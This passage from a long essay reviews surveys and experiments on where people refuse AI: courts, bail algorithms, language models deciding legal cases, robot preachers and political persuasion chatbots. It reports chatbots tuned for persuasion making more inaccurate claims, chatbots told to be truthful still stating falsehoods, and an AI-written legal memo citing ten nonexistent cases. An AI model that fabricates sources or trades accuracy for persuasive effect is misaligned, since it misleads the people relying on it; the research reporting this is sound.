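| Courts | Italy's Law 132 (2025) | Leaving law, facts, evidence or the ruling to AI | Courts, for organization, administration and simplifying judicial work |
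| Courts | China's judicial opinion (2022) | AI deciding in place of a judge | Judges, for drafts, similar cases and other reference material |
| Courts | France's judge-profiling ban (2019) | Using names to evaluate, compare or predict judges and clerks | Anyone, to analyze rulings without assessing named individuals |
| Credit, hiring and similar decisions | GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Organizations, under three exceptions or with meaningful human involvement |
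| Therapy | Illinois and Nevada laws (2025) | Offering AI as a therapist | Licensed professionals, for administration and, in Illinois, some supervised support |
| Companionship | New York and California laws | Running companion chatbots without the required disclosures and suicide procedures | Companies and users, if the chatbot meets these conditions |
| Companionship | China's draft rules (2025) | Designing for dependence; imitating elderly users' relatives | Companies, with reminders, human takeover and consent for minors |
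| Marriage | Ohio's House Bill 469 (proposed) | Legal marriage to AI | Anyone, in a relationship without legal status |
| Elections | EU Regulation 2024/900 | Targeting voters online without consent or with sensitive data | Campaigns, to write messages and to target people who have consented |
| Nuclear weapons | US policy and the Biden–Xi statement | Removing human control over the decision to launch | Armed forces, for analysis that people check |
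| Preaching | Pope Leo XIV's guidance (2026) | Preparing homilies with AI | Catholics, for uses that do not replace relationships with God and others |
| Sacred texts | Jewish law on Torah scrolls | Using a machine-written scroll in worship | Specialists, to check scrolls for mistakes |

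## Surveys and experiments on where people refuse AI

Legislatures, courts and religious authorities made most of the rules that reserve decisions to people. Surveys and experiments can test whether the public would reserve the same decisions, and whether it would still do so if AI performed better. The second question is harder to test because someone who rejects an AI judge may object to any machine or only to current ones.

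### Areas where Americans want no AI

In June 2025 the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults what role AI should play in ten areas. The table shows seven of those areas, with figures from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Most of the remaining respondents were unsure.

| Area | No role at all | A small or big role |
|---|---|---|
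| Advising people about their faith in God | 73% | 11% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 66% | 19% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 60% | 27% |
| Selecting who should serve on a jury | 47% | 33% |
| Providing mental health support | 36% | 46% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 22% | 61% |
| Forecasting the weather | 12% | 74% |

Fear of serious mistakes does not explain this order well. If AI wrongly identifies someone as a suspect, that person may go to jail, yet only 22 percent want AI kept out of that work. More than three times as many want it kept out of giving advice about God, even though people can ignore the advice.

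The Pew answers do not show that most Americans object on principle. Someone could answer "no role at all" because they think a machine has no business discussing God, or because they think today's chatbots give bad advice. Many people may refuse to let AI judge whether a couple could fall in love because they think nobody can predict it. Pew also asked about choosing jurors, which is a much smaller task than replacing them, and did not ask about verdicts.

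Americans have grown more concerned about AI as they have heard more about it. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26 to 47 percent. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Adults under 30 had heard the most, and 58 percent of them expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 40 percent of people aged 65 and over. Still, 73 percent of all adults would let AI help at least a little with their daily tasks.

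Pew's April 2026 roundup of its AI research, *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi), takes its figure on concern from the June 2025 survey, so that figure describes opinion before the AI systems of 2026.

### Jobs that people would keep human even if AI did them better

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate objections to AI's performance from objections on principle. They surveyed 2,357 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and politics, about 940 occupations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that each participant rated a sample of jobs twice. The first rating was for AI as it is now, and the second was for AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. If support rose between the two ratings, the original objection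 was about performance. The researchers also used a scale from 1 to 7 to measure moral repugnance, the sense that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and another 28% if AI became better and cheaper, but did not support automating the other 42%. People considered only about 12% of all occupations morally off-limits. They were reluctant to automate the remaining 30%, roughly, but did not find the idea repugnant. Baking and operating nuclear reactors were among the jobs they did not support automating even if AI performed better.

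Clergy had the highest repugnance score, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges and hearing officers (5.62) and athletes (5.52). File clerks scored 2.17. The survey produced 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so the order of the top few jobs means little, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is too large to be chance.

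The hearing officers are the most surprising entry. In the United States, these administrative law judges decide matters such as disability benefit claims, often in large numbers. Huq would consider machines for decisions that officials make in bulk, but the public placed these judges almost level with therapists.

The score for athletes suggests that the scale measures more than one thing. A robot sprinter would wrong nobody, and people who dislike the idea may just want to watch humans run. Susskind treats such a wish as a preference, not a moral limit. A high score therefore does not show whether people think automation would wrong a defendant or a child, or would only make the activity pointless.

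The second rating also depends on participants being able to imagine AI that outperforms a person, and it is unclear what outperforming a priest would involve. Someone who cannot believe that a machine would comfort a frightened child better than a nursery worker will give the same answer both times, so their objection will look principled even though it rests on a doubt about performance.

People were much more willing to let AI help. According to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), 94 percent favored using current AI to assist human workers. Pew found that 70 percent of Americans accept AI in searching for benefit fraud, yet Friis and Riley list fraud examiners among the jobs where capable AI meets moral resistance. This apparent conflict may arise because people can accept AI as a tool for fraud examiners and still object to it replacing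 them.

The occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White workers and women. If employers followed public opinion, automation would therefore fall more heavily on lower-paid workers.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, found that most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if it proved beneficial. A single underlying attitude best explained their answers about different uses, which included art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, according to the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*The moralization of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

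That finding is a problem for anyone who cites polls to support a particular exclusion. If the same people object to AI art, AI lawyers and AI partners, they may be expressing a general dislike of AI rather than a view about what courts or love require. The finding is compatible with Friis and Riley's results, because some people can be more hostile to AI than others while nearly everyone minds a robot priest more than a robot file clerk. But researchers cannot distinguish general dislike from a specific objection with a survey that asks only about priests.

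Researchers have also tried to measure principled objections directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers acknowledge that these statements are poorly suited to detecting objections that depend on results. A person who expects such weapons to kill civilians by mistake could agree with all three statements, then change her mind if the weapons made fewer such mistakes than soldiers do.

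Small differences in wording matter too. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports an average acceptability rating of 3.03 for relying on AI for spiritual guidance, slightly higher than the 2.73 for letting AI make hiring decisions "without human review". Given Pew's evidence, one would expect faith to rank near the bottom. But the hiring question ruled out any human check, while people answering the spiritual question could imagine a believer who also talks to a priest.

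### The fairness of a human and an AI judge

Defenders of human verdicts argue that a court owes a defendant a human judge even if a machine would decide just as well. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether Americans consider a human judge fairer. In September 2020, 1,710 adults each read a short story in which a legal decision went against a man named John. Depending on the version, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court denied him bail on a marijuana charge, or he received the maximum sentence of fifteen years for manslaughter.

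The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When the reasoning was clear, the decision followed a flowchart that John could retrace to see how much each factor had mattered. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7.

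Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points lower on fairness than the human's. In a second study, which had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points. In that study, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and clear reasoning raised them by 0.30, so an algorithm that offered both scored about as well as a human judge who offered neither.

The preference for human judges remained when both the human and the algorithm offered a hearing and a clear explanation, because these improvements helped both about equally. The comparison matters most where courts are too busy to hear everyone, since a defendant there may have to choose between a judge who decides from the file and an algorithm that offers a hearing.

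The gap was small compared with other differences. On average, people gave about 4.4 points to an algorithm that sentenced John to fifteen years, and 3.6 to a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. The gap also did not grow significantly when John's liberty was at stake, although Susienka's argument implies that a human judge matters far more in the manslaughter case than in the dispute over a camera. The first study had a few hundred people read each story, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

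Chen and colleagues then estimated how much four beliefs contributed to the algorithm's lower ratings. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent, doubts about whether the algorithm understood John's perspective for 12 percent, and doubts about whether John felt heard for only 2 percent. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can check. If they are roughly right, most of the objection would weaken as people came to trust the software. But the four beliefs account for only about 70 percent of the gap, so some of the rest may reflect a principled objection that the study did not measure.

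The result on accuracy also reveals a difficulty with the equal-accuracy test, because when philosophers stipulate that two judges are equally good, participants may not believe it. The bail story described both the judge and the algorithm as able to predict "to a very high degree of accuracy", and people still thought the algorithm was wrong more often. The same disbelief could have inflated the number of jobs that Friis and Riley found to be off-limits.

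*Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) reports a similar doubt about quality. In four experiments, people overestimated how unusual their own moral character was, and they resisted moral scoring because they expected AI to miss what was unusual about them. This objection, which resembles one of Susienka's, is partly mistaken, because most people are more typical than they think, and better software could address the rest.

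People are also more open to AI checking moral decisions than making them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 47 points for checking compliance with moral rules and 34 for making the moral decision. Of those who considered the checking role, 35 percent mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, while 52 percent of those who considered the deciding role said that moral situations are too emotional, subjective or complex for a machine. Jewish law makes a similar distinction between writing a Torah scroll and checking it.

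People may respect a court's decisions less even if AI only helps make them. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports experiments in which the more judges or legislators had used AI, the less moral authority people granted the law. Rules like Italy's and China's would not fully prevent that loss of respect.

### Robot preachers and an AI Jesus

The strongest experiments on worship took place in working temples. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) describes a first study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot named Mindar has preached since 2019. The researchers surveyed visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher, and analyzed answers from 398 people after excluding those who had come specially to see the robot. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could give any of it to the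 temple. Eighty percent of those who had heard a human gave something, compared with 68 percent of those who had heard Mindar. On questions about credibility, including whether the preacher believed the sermon, visitors rated human preachers 3.5 out of 5 and the robot 3.1.

The researchers did not randomly assign the Kyoto visitors to a preacher, and the two groups differed from the start. In Mindar's audience, 39 percent believed in God, compared with 62 percent in the human preacher's. The sermons also differed, and Mindar's included special effects. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier gifts, but such adjustments cannot account for every difference between the two audiences.

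A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, solved most of these problems. A robot delivered the sermon on some days and a person delivered the same sermon on others, with the days chosen at random. The 239 visitors received five Singapore dollars each. Those who had heard the robot donated less, were less willing to hand out flyers, and found both the preacher and the temple less credible. The researchers randomized days rather than individuals, over only two weeks, so a few unusual days could have affected the result. The study is still good evidence that people respond to who is preaching as well as to what the preacher says.

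In the third study, which used no robot, Jackson and colleagues showed 274 American Christians the same sermon online, telling some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. One of the researchers had actually written it. Participants imagined hearing the sermon at their own church. Those who thought AI had written it expected to feel less religious commitment than those who thought a preacher had (5.4 out of 10, compared with 6.4). They also rated the author as less credible (4.4, compared with 7.6).

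Because the text was the same, the difference came entirely from what people believed about its author. That fits the view that a sermon is partly witness. It also implies that a minister who secretly used AI would lose nothing until someone found out. The study did not test how people would respond to a minister who had studied an AI-written sermon and agreed with it.

The paper's title is stronger than its measurements support, because keeping a few dollars after one sermon is very different from losing one's faith. Mindar also recites a fixed text, so the visitors in Kyoto were reacting to a machine much less capable than a current chatbot.

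People responded more warmly to an "AI Jesus" that St. Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, installed in its confessional in 2024 as part of an art installation. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) includes the installation among recent experiments with AI in religion. Visitors spoke to an avatar on a screen, which answered in their language. The chapel did not offer this as confession and warned people not to disclose personal information. According to press reports, about a thousand people tried it over two months. Of more than 230 who gave feedback, around two-thirds described a spiritual experience. Others said they could not talk to a machine, and a local reporter found some of its answers trite.

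Those figures are compatible with the temple studies, because people who dislike the idea of an AI Jesus could walk past the booth, most visitors left no feedback, and nobody compared the avatar with a priest in the same confessional. A visitor can also have a spiritual experience in front of a painting without mistaking it for a pastor. Lucerne does show that some people value what a majority would refuse. But Marco Schmid, the chapel's theologian, said he would not install such a figure permanently because the responsibility would be too great.

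### What a refusal can justify

A better experiment would find the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost at which each person would accept AI. Chan and Kurtis (2026) have registered one in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*. It will cover uses such as AI judges and autonomous weapons, with about 1,500 US adults. Someone who refuses AI at every level of improvement probably has a principled objection, provided they believe the figures.

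People can abandon even sincere moral objections to a technology. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought in vitro fertilization was against God's will. In 1978, weeks after the first IVF birth, Gallup found 60 percent in favor. Attitudes to AI could move in either direction, since Americans' concern about it rose sharply in 2023 as chatbots became common. Riley himself warns that people who accept automation in a survey may be less comfortable when it happens.

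People also do things they tell pollsters they oppose, and the spread of companion chatbots is a better guide to what they will use than a poll about love. Stated attitudes still have some predictive value. Marginal Revolution reports that people who moralized AI more strongly by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, used it 42 percent less. But use does not prove approval. A man who talks to a chatbot every night may still think his city should have given him somewhere to meet people.

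A majority's distaste for something cannot show that it is wrong. In 1958 only 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, but that was no reason to forbid it. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of the confessional needs an argument that would hold even if most people liked the idea of using it there.

Public attitudes can still matter to a decision about AI. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that the public distrusts may work badly even if the distrust is mistaken. A preacher may likewise be ineffective if nobody finds them credible. On Walzer's theory of shared meanings, attitudes matter more directly. These reasons last only as long as the attitudes do, so they justify a provisional exclusion, even when people regard their attitudes as principles.

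Such reasons also apply more strongly to institutions that everyone shares. A defendant cannot choose a different criminal court, so a judge most citizens consider unfair is a problem for everyone. A believer who asks a chatbot about God imposes nothing on the 73 percent of Americans who think AI should have no part in answering such questions.

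## Studies of how well judges and algorithms decide

A court may work badly if the public distrusts it or if its judges make mistakes that a computer would have avoided. The harm from keeping AI out of court depends on how often judges make such mistakes. Bail is the easiest decision to study because it rests largely on a prediction that later events can prove wrong. Studies of bail can estimate the harm from excluding AI, but they can't show whether a defendant is owed a human judge anyway.

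### Bail in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 758,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to use a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court, an outcome the study calls "crime" for short.

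Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed, no record shows which decision was right. The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, such as that the defendant was drunk or had arrived with his family.

The researchers' solution relied on differences in strictness among judges who see similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 20 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 17 of them miss court. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90 and select the ten it rates riskiest for jail. The records show whether the remaining 80 came to court, because the lenient judge released them all. If only 14 of them missed court, the algorithm chose better than the strict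 judge while jailing the same number of people.

This method can test only an algorithm that jails more people than a lenient judge does. To estimate the effect of using the algorithm citywide, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records, then check how much the results depended on that assumption. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Judges were jailing about 26 of every 100 defendants, so a 41.9 percent reduction would mean jailing about 15.

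The judges made their worst mistakes with the highest-risk defendants. They released almost half of those the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court. The simulated gains also included less violent crime, and the researchers found that the city could achieve them while reducing racial disparities in jail.

Courthouse News reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This suggests that the benefit of an algorithm depends partly on which judge it replaces. The estimate is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the other judges predict well.

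### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The New York figures are for an algorithm whose choices take effect. Courts have mostly used algorithms to advise judges, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Kosuke Imai, a statistician at Harvard, and colleagues tested how such advice affects decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, using a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score assigns points for nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record, so it is much simpler than the New York algorithm. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the score before deciding whether to require cash bail.

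Random assignment helps with the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700 without cash bail, and 120 of those miss court or commit a crime. With the score, judges release 670 without cash bail, and 110 of those do. Because the groups are alike, the 30 additional people required to post bail must include ten who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. The other 20 did not need bail, so the score would have prevented ten decisions that were too lenient and caused 20 that were too strict.

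*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial in one county where seeing an algorithm's score did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. The researchers also estimated that the score or a large language model, deciding alone, would have done worse than the judge. Keeping these tools away from judges in that county would have reduced accuracy little or not at all, although a trial of this size could have missed a small benefit.

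The two studies are compatible because they examined different tools and measured different things. The New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of cases, while the Wisconsin score uses a short list of factors. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how much a city would gain by letting a good algorithm decide, whereas the Wisconsin trial measured the benefit to a county of showing its judges a simple score.

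Algorithmic advice can influence judges' decisions. Albright (2024) studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 50 percent more common. Albright argues that the recommendation protects the judge's reputation, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A recommendation can therefore change a decision without giving the judge new information about the defendant, even when a rule reserves the decision to a person.

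Marginal cases are only part of a court's work, so a large effect on them may barely change the overall figures. Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews the research on risk assessment and concludes that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If so, courts could achieve most of the gain that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated only by letting the algorithm decide or by making judges justify every departure from it. Defenders of human judgment most want to exclude these two arrangements.

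### The COMPAS dispute

A more accurate score may still be unfair, and people may disagree about how to measure fairness. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined its use in Broward County, Florida, and reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims could be true. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B, and that a score labels 60 people in group A and 20 in group B as high risk. In both groups, 60 percent of those labeled high risk reoffend and 10 percent of the others do, so the score meets Northpointe's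 standard. But among people who do not reoffend, it labels 40 percent of group A as high risk (24 of 60) and only 10 percent of group B (8 of 80). No score can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect. Judges who sort defendants into high and low risk face the same conflict, so banning the score would not remove the unfairness and would make it harder to measure.

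### Language models and the war crimes case

Risk scores predict what a defendant will do, but most of a judge's work is applying law to facts. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested whether a language model could do this, using an experiment that legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges heard a simulated appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. He had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically toward the crimes.

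Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received a precedent under which the conviction should be upheld, and the other half received one under which it should be overturned. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, but the defendant's character after the war was not supposed to be.

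Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, and ran each of the four versions 25 times. GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. His character influenced the judges more than the precedent did. When the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the sympathetic man's conviction every time, but only about 40 percent of the judges who saw that version did. All the judges who saw the same precedent with the unsympathetic man upheld his conviction. Law students in a separate experiment decided much like GPT-4o.

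The judges' result is less secure than the model's, because the 31 judges were divided among four versions, with about eight judges for each. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from them. The published version, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), adds that a judge might reasonably treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's intent. GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the trial judgment, which ran to about 164,000 words, more than the model could take in at once.

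The researchers tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges, but none worked. They suggest that a model trained on legal texts learns the "official story", in which judges simply apply the law. The judges in the experiment also wrote opinions that fit this story. None mentioned sympathy, although it had apparently affected their decisions.

### A car accident and a limit on damages

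A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with a more ordinary one in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). They used an experiment in which Spamann and Daniel Klerman had asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. A woman was badly injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the award at $250,000.

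Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that state to be the one where both friends lived. They also varied the state where the accident happened and which friend seemed more deserving.

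GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52 percent of the time. The table shows the judges' rate for each version.

| Imagined court | What the law required | Judges who followed it, injured woman sympathetic | Judges who followed it, driver sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Cap on damages | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | No cap | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Cap on damages | 18% | 33% |
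| South Dakota | No cap | 54% | 75% |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31 percent of them applied it, although the law required it in 46 percent of their cases. They avoided it more often in South Dakota, where the vaguer standard gave them more discretion. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. In three of the four rows, however, the judges were more likely to follow the law when the driver was sympathetic. With about eight judges in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

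Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, also scored 100 percent. Only older models without step-by-step reasoning did worse than the judges, and only slightly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and models released in 2026 cannot improve on a perfect score. Distinguishing among these models would require harder cases, perhaps with contradictory witnesses or conflicting precedents. The 200 runs are GPT-5's repeated answers to one problem, so they show how consistent it is on that problem but not how it would do on 200 different ones.

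### Whether a judge should follow the law so closely

Lawyers call GPT-5's approach "formalism" and have argued for a century about whether it is good judging. Legal realists hold that judges do, and perhaps should, consider fairness and the consequences of a ruling as well as the legal rules. On that view, the judges who avoided the cap may have been doing justice to a woman with severe injuries. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps as unconstitutional. South Dakota's standard also gives judges discretion, so some of the "errors" there may have been legitimate decisions.

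In an April 2026 lecture, Posner pointed out that law students are formalists too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he expects judges to rely on AI more and more but not to be replaced by it. One reason is that a model's stated arguments may not be what produced its answer. This concern is fair, but it also applies to the judges in the war crimes experiment. Another reason is that judges belong to a complex system of courts that responds to political and social pressure, which would be hard to replicate. Posner wants a human to decide cases so close that they could go either way, "so we can argue about it".

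The driver's complaint against the realist judges is stronger than it appears in this debate. He would have to pay about half of the $750,000 himself, and in half of the versions the law entitled him to a cap. When a supreme court strikes down a cap, it does so openly, and voters and legislators can respond. But if a trial judge dislikes the cap and therefore finds that another state's law applies, the driver can't answer the judge's objection to the cap, because the judge will discuss only which state matters more in the opinion.

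The judges in the war crimes case also may not have shown the kind of mercy that Henderson and Brennan-Marquez want to preserve. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of remorse from that of nationality. Some of what looks like human understanding may have been prejudice, in which case a Serbian defendant might well prefer to be judged by the formalist.

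These experiments therefore clearly measure how closely judges follow the law, but whether they measure how well judges decide is disputed. A country that wants judges to apply its statutes as written loses a good deal by excluding language models from such cases. The loss is smaller for a country that relies on judges to soften harsh statutes. If that country did use models, it would have to decide whether to train them on the law as written or as judges actually apply it.

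Sentencing is even harder to score because nobody knows the correct sentence, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence given by a group of judges. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers take this to suggest that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

That conclusion depends on the judges' average sentence being about right. Suppose five judges give the same burglar two, three, four, five and six years, and a model gives four and a half. The model misses the four-year average by half a year, and the judges miss it by 1.2 years on average. But if two years was the right sentence, the model is wrong by two and a half years and the judges by only two on average. The comparison is good evidence that models would reduce "noise" in sentencing, but weaker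 evidence that their sentences would be right.

### AI in judges' chambers

Federal judges in the United States have begun using AI before these questions are settled. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Of the 112 who replied, just over 60 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

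Most of this use was for tasks other than deciding cases. The most common purposes were legal research, reported by 30 percent of the judges, and document review, reported by 15.5 percent. Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them. Research can still influence a result, since a judge who asks a tool for the leading cases may never see the ones it leaves out. One judge described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had AI write a memo on a question she had already researched. The memo cited eleven cases, ten of which did not exist.

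The survey's main weakness is that 390 of the 502 judges did not answer. A random sample of 112 would normally have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that assumes the judges who replied resemble those who did not. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, or judges who use AI may have preferred not to admit it. The share of users among all 502 would be about 14 percent if none of the missing judges had used AI, and about 91 percent if all of them had. The true share is probably much nearer the reported figure than either extreme, but there is no way to tell from the survey how near. The survey is least informative about the courts of appeals, where only six judges replied.

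The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they listed products by name, 38 percent of judges said they had never used any of them at work. When they asked what judges used AI for, 51 percent chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 judges who had just reported using a listed tool. Some judges evidently do not count an AI feature inside a familiar legal database as AI.

That confusion also affects the figures on prohibition. Of the judges, 20.4 percent formally prohibited AI in their chambers, another 17.6 percent discouraged it, a third permitted it and 24.1 percent had no official policy. But one judge who reported a formal prohibition let clerks use AI for legal research, while some who permitted AI did not allow its use for drafting orders or opinions. Several judges did not know whether their clerks used AI, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell.

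## Experiments on AI persuasion of voters and AI companionship

A chatbot that argues with a voter or keeps a lonely person company affects that person directly, whereas a judge who asks a language model for research still decides the case. These two uses are therefore a good test of the claim that AI harms a domain by pursuing a measurable goal. Researchers can set the goal, such as changing a voter's opinion, and measure the effect on things the goal leaves out, such as accuracy.

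### Training a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They had 19 language models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for an average of about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

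The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. Part of this effect came from conversation, since talking to an earlier version of GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers then trained some of the models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a "reward model", which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is optimization in the strict sense, and the reward model did not measure whether a reply was true. The table compares this method with other ways of changing the chatbot.

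| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Imitating the most persuasive past conversations (open models) | No clear gain | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points | Accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% in the March 2025 GPT-4o |
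| Giving it information about the listener | +0.4 points | Not reported |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 points | Larger models more accurate when later training was the same |

The reward model raised the effect of one small open model from about six points to nine, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model. A campaign could run a model as small as the open one on a laptop. Using personal information about the listener, which worries many people most, added very little to the effect.

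Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent for the average chatbot they tested. This loss of accuracy resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which anything left out of the objective declines as the score rises.

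The resemblance is only partial, because the models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The number of claims mattered more than their truth, and models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. A designer who added accuracy to the objective might therefore lose little persuasive power.

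### Three national elections

An opinion about housing policy may be easier to change than a vote for president. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments in which voters talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations lasted only a few rounds.

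In the American experiment, with about 2,300 participants, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at about ten points among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

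The chatbots persuaded mainly by making factual claims about policy, and those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In Nature Asia (2025), the commentators Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that these inaccuracies occurred even though the chatbots were instructed to be truthful. David Rand, a senior author of both the British study and the election study, said in a release published by AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." Checking each sentence for accuracy could therefore fail to catch a misleading argument.

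### Debaters, canvassers and eight weeks of ordinary use

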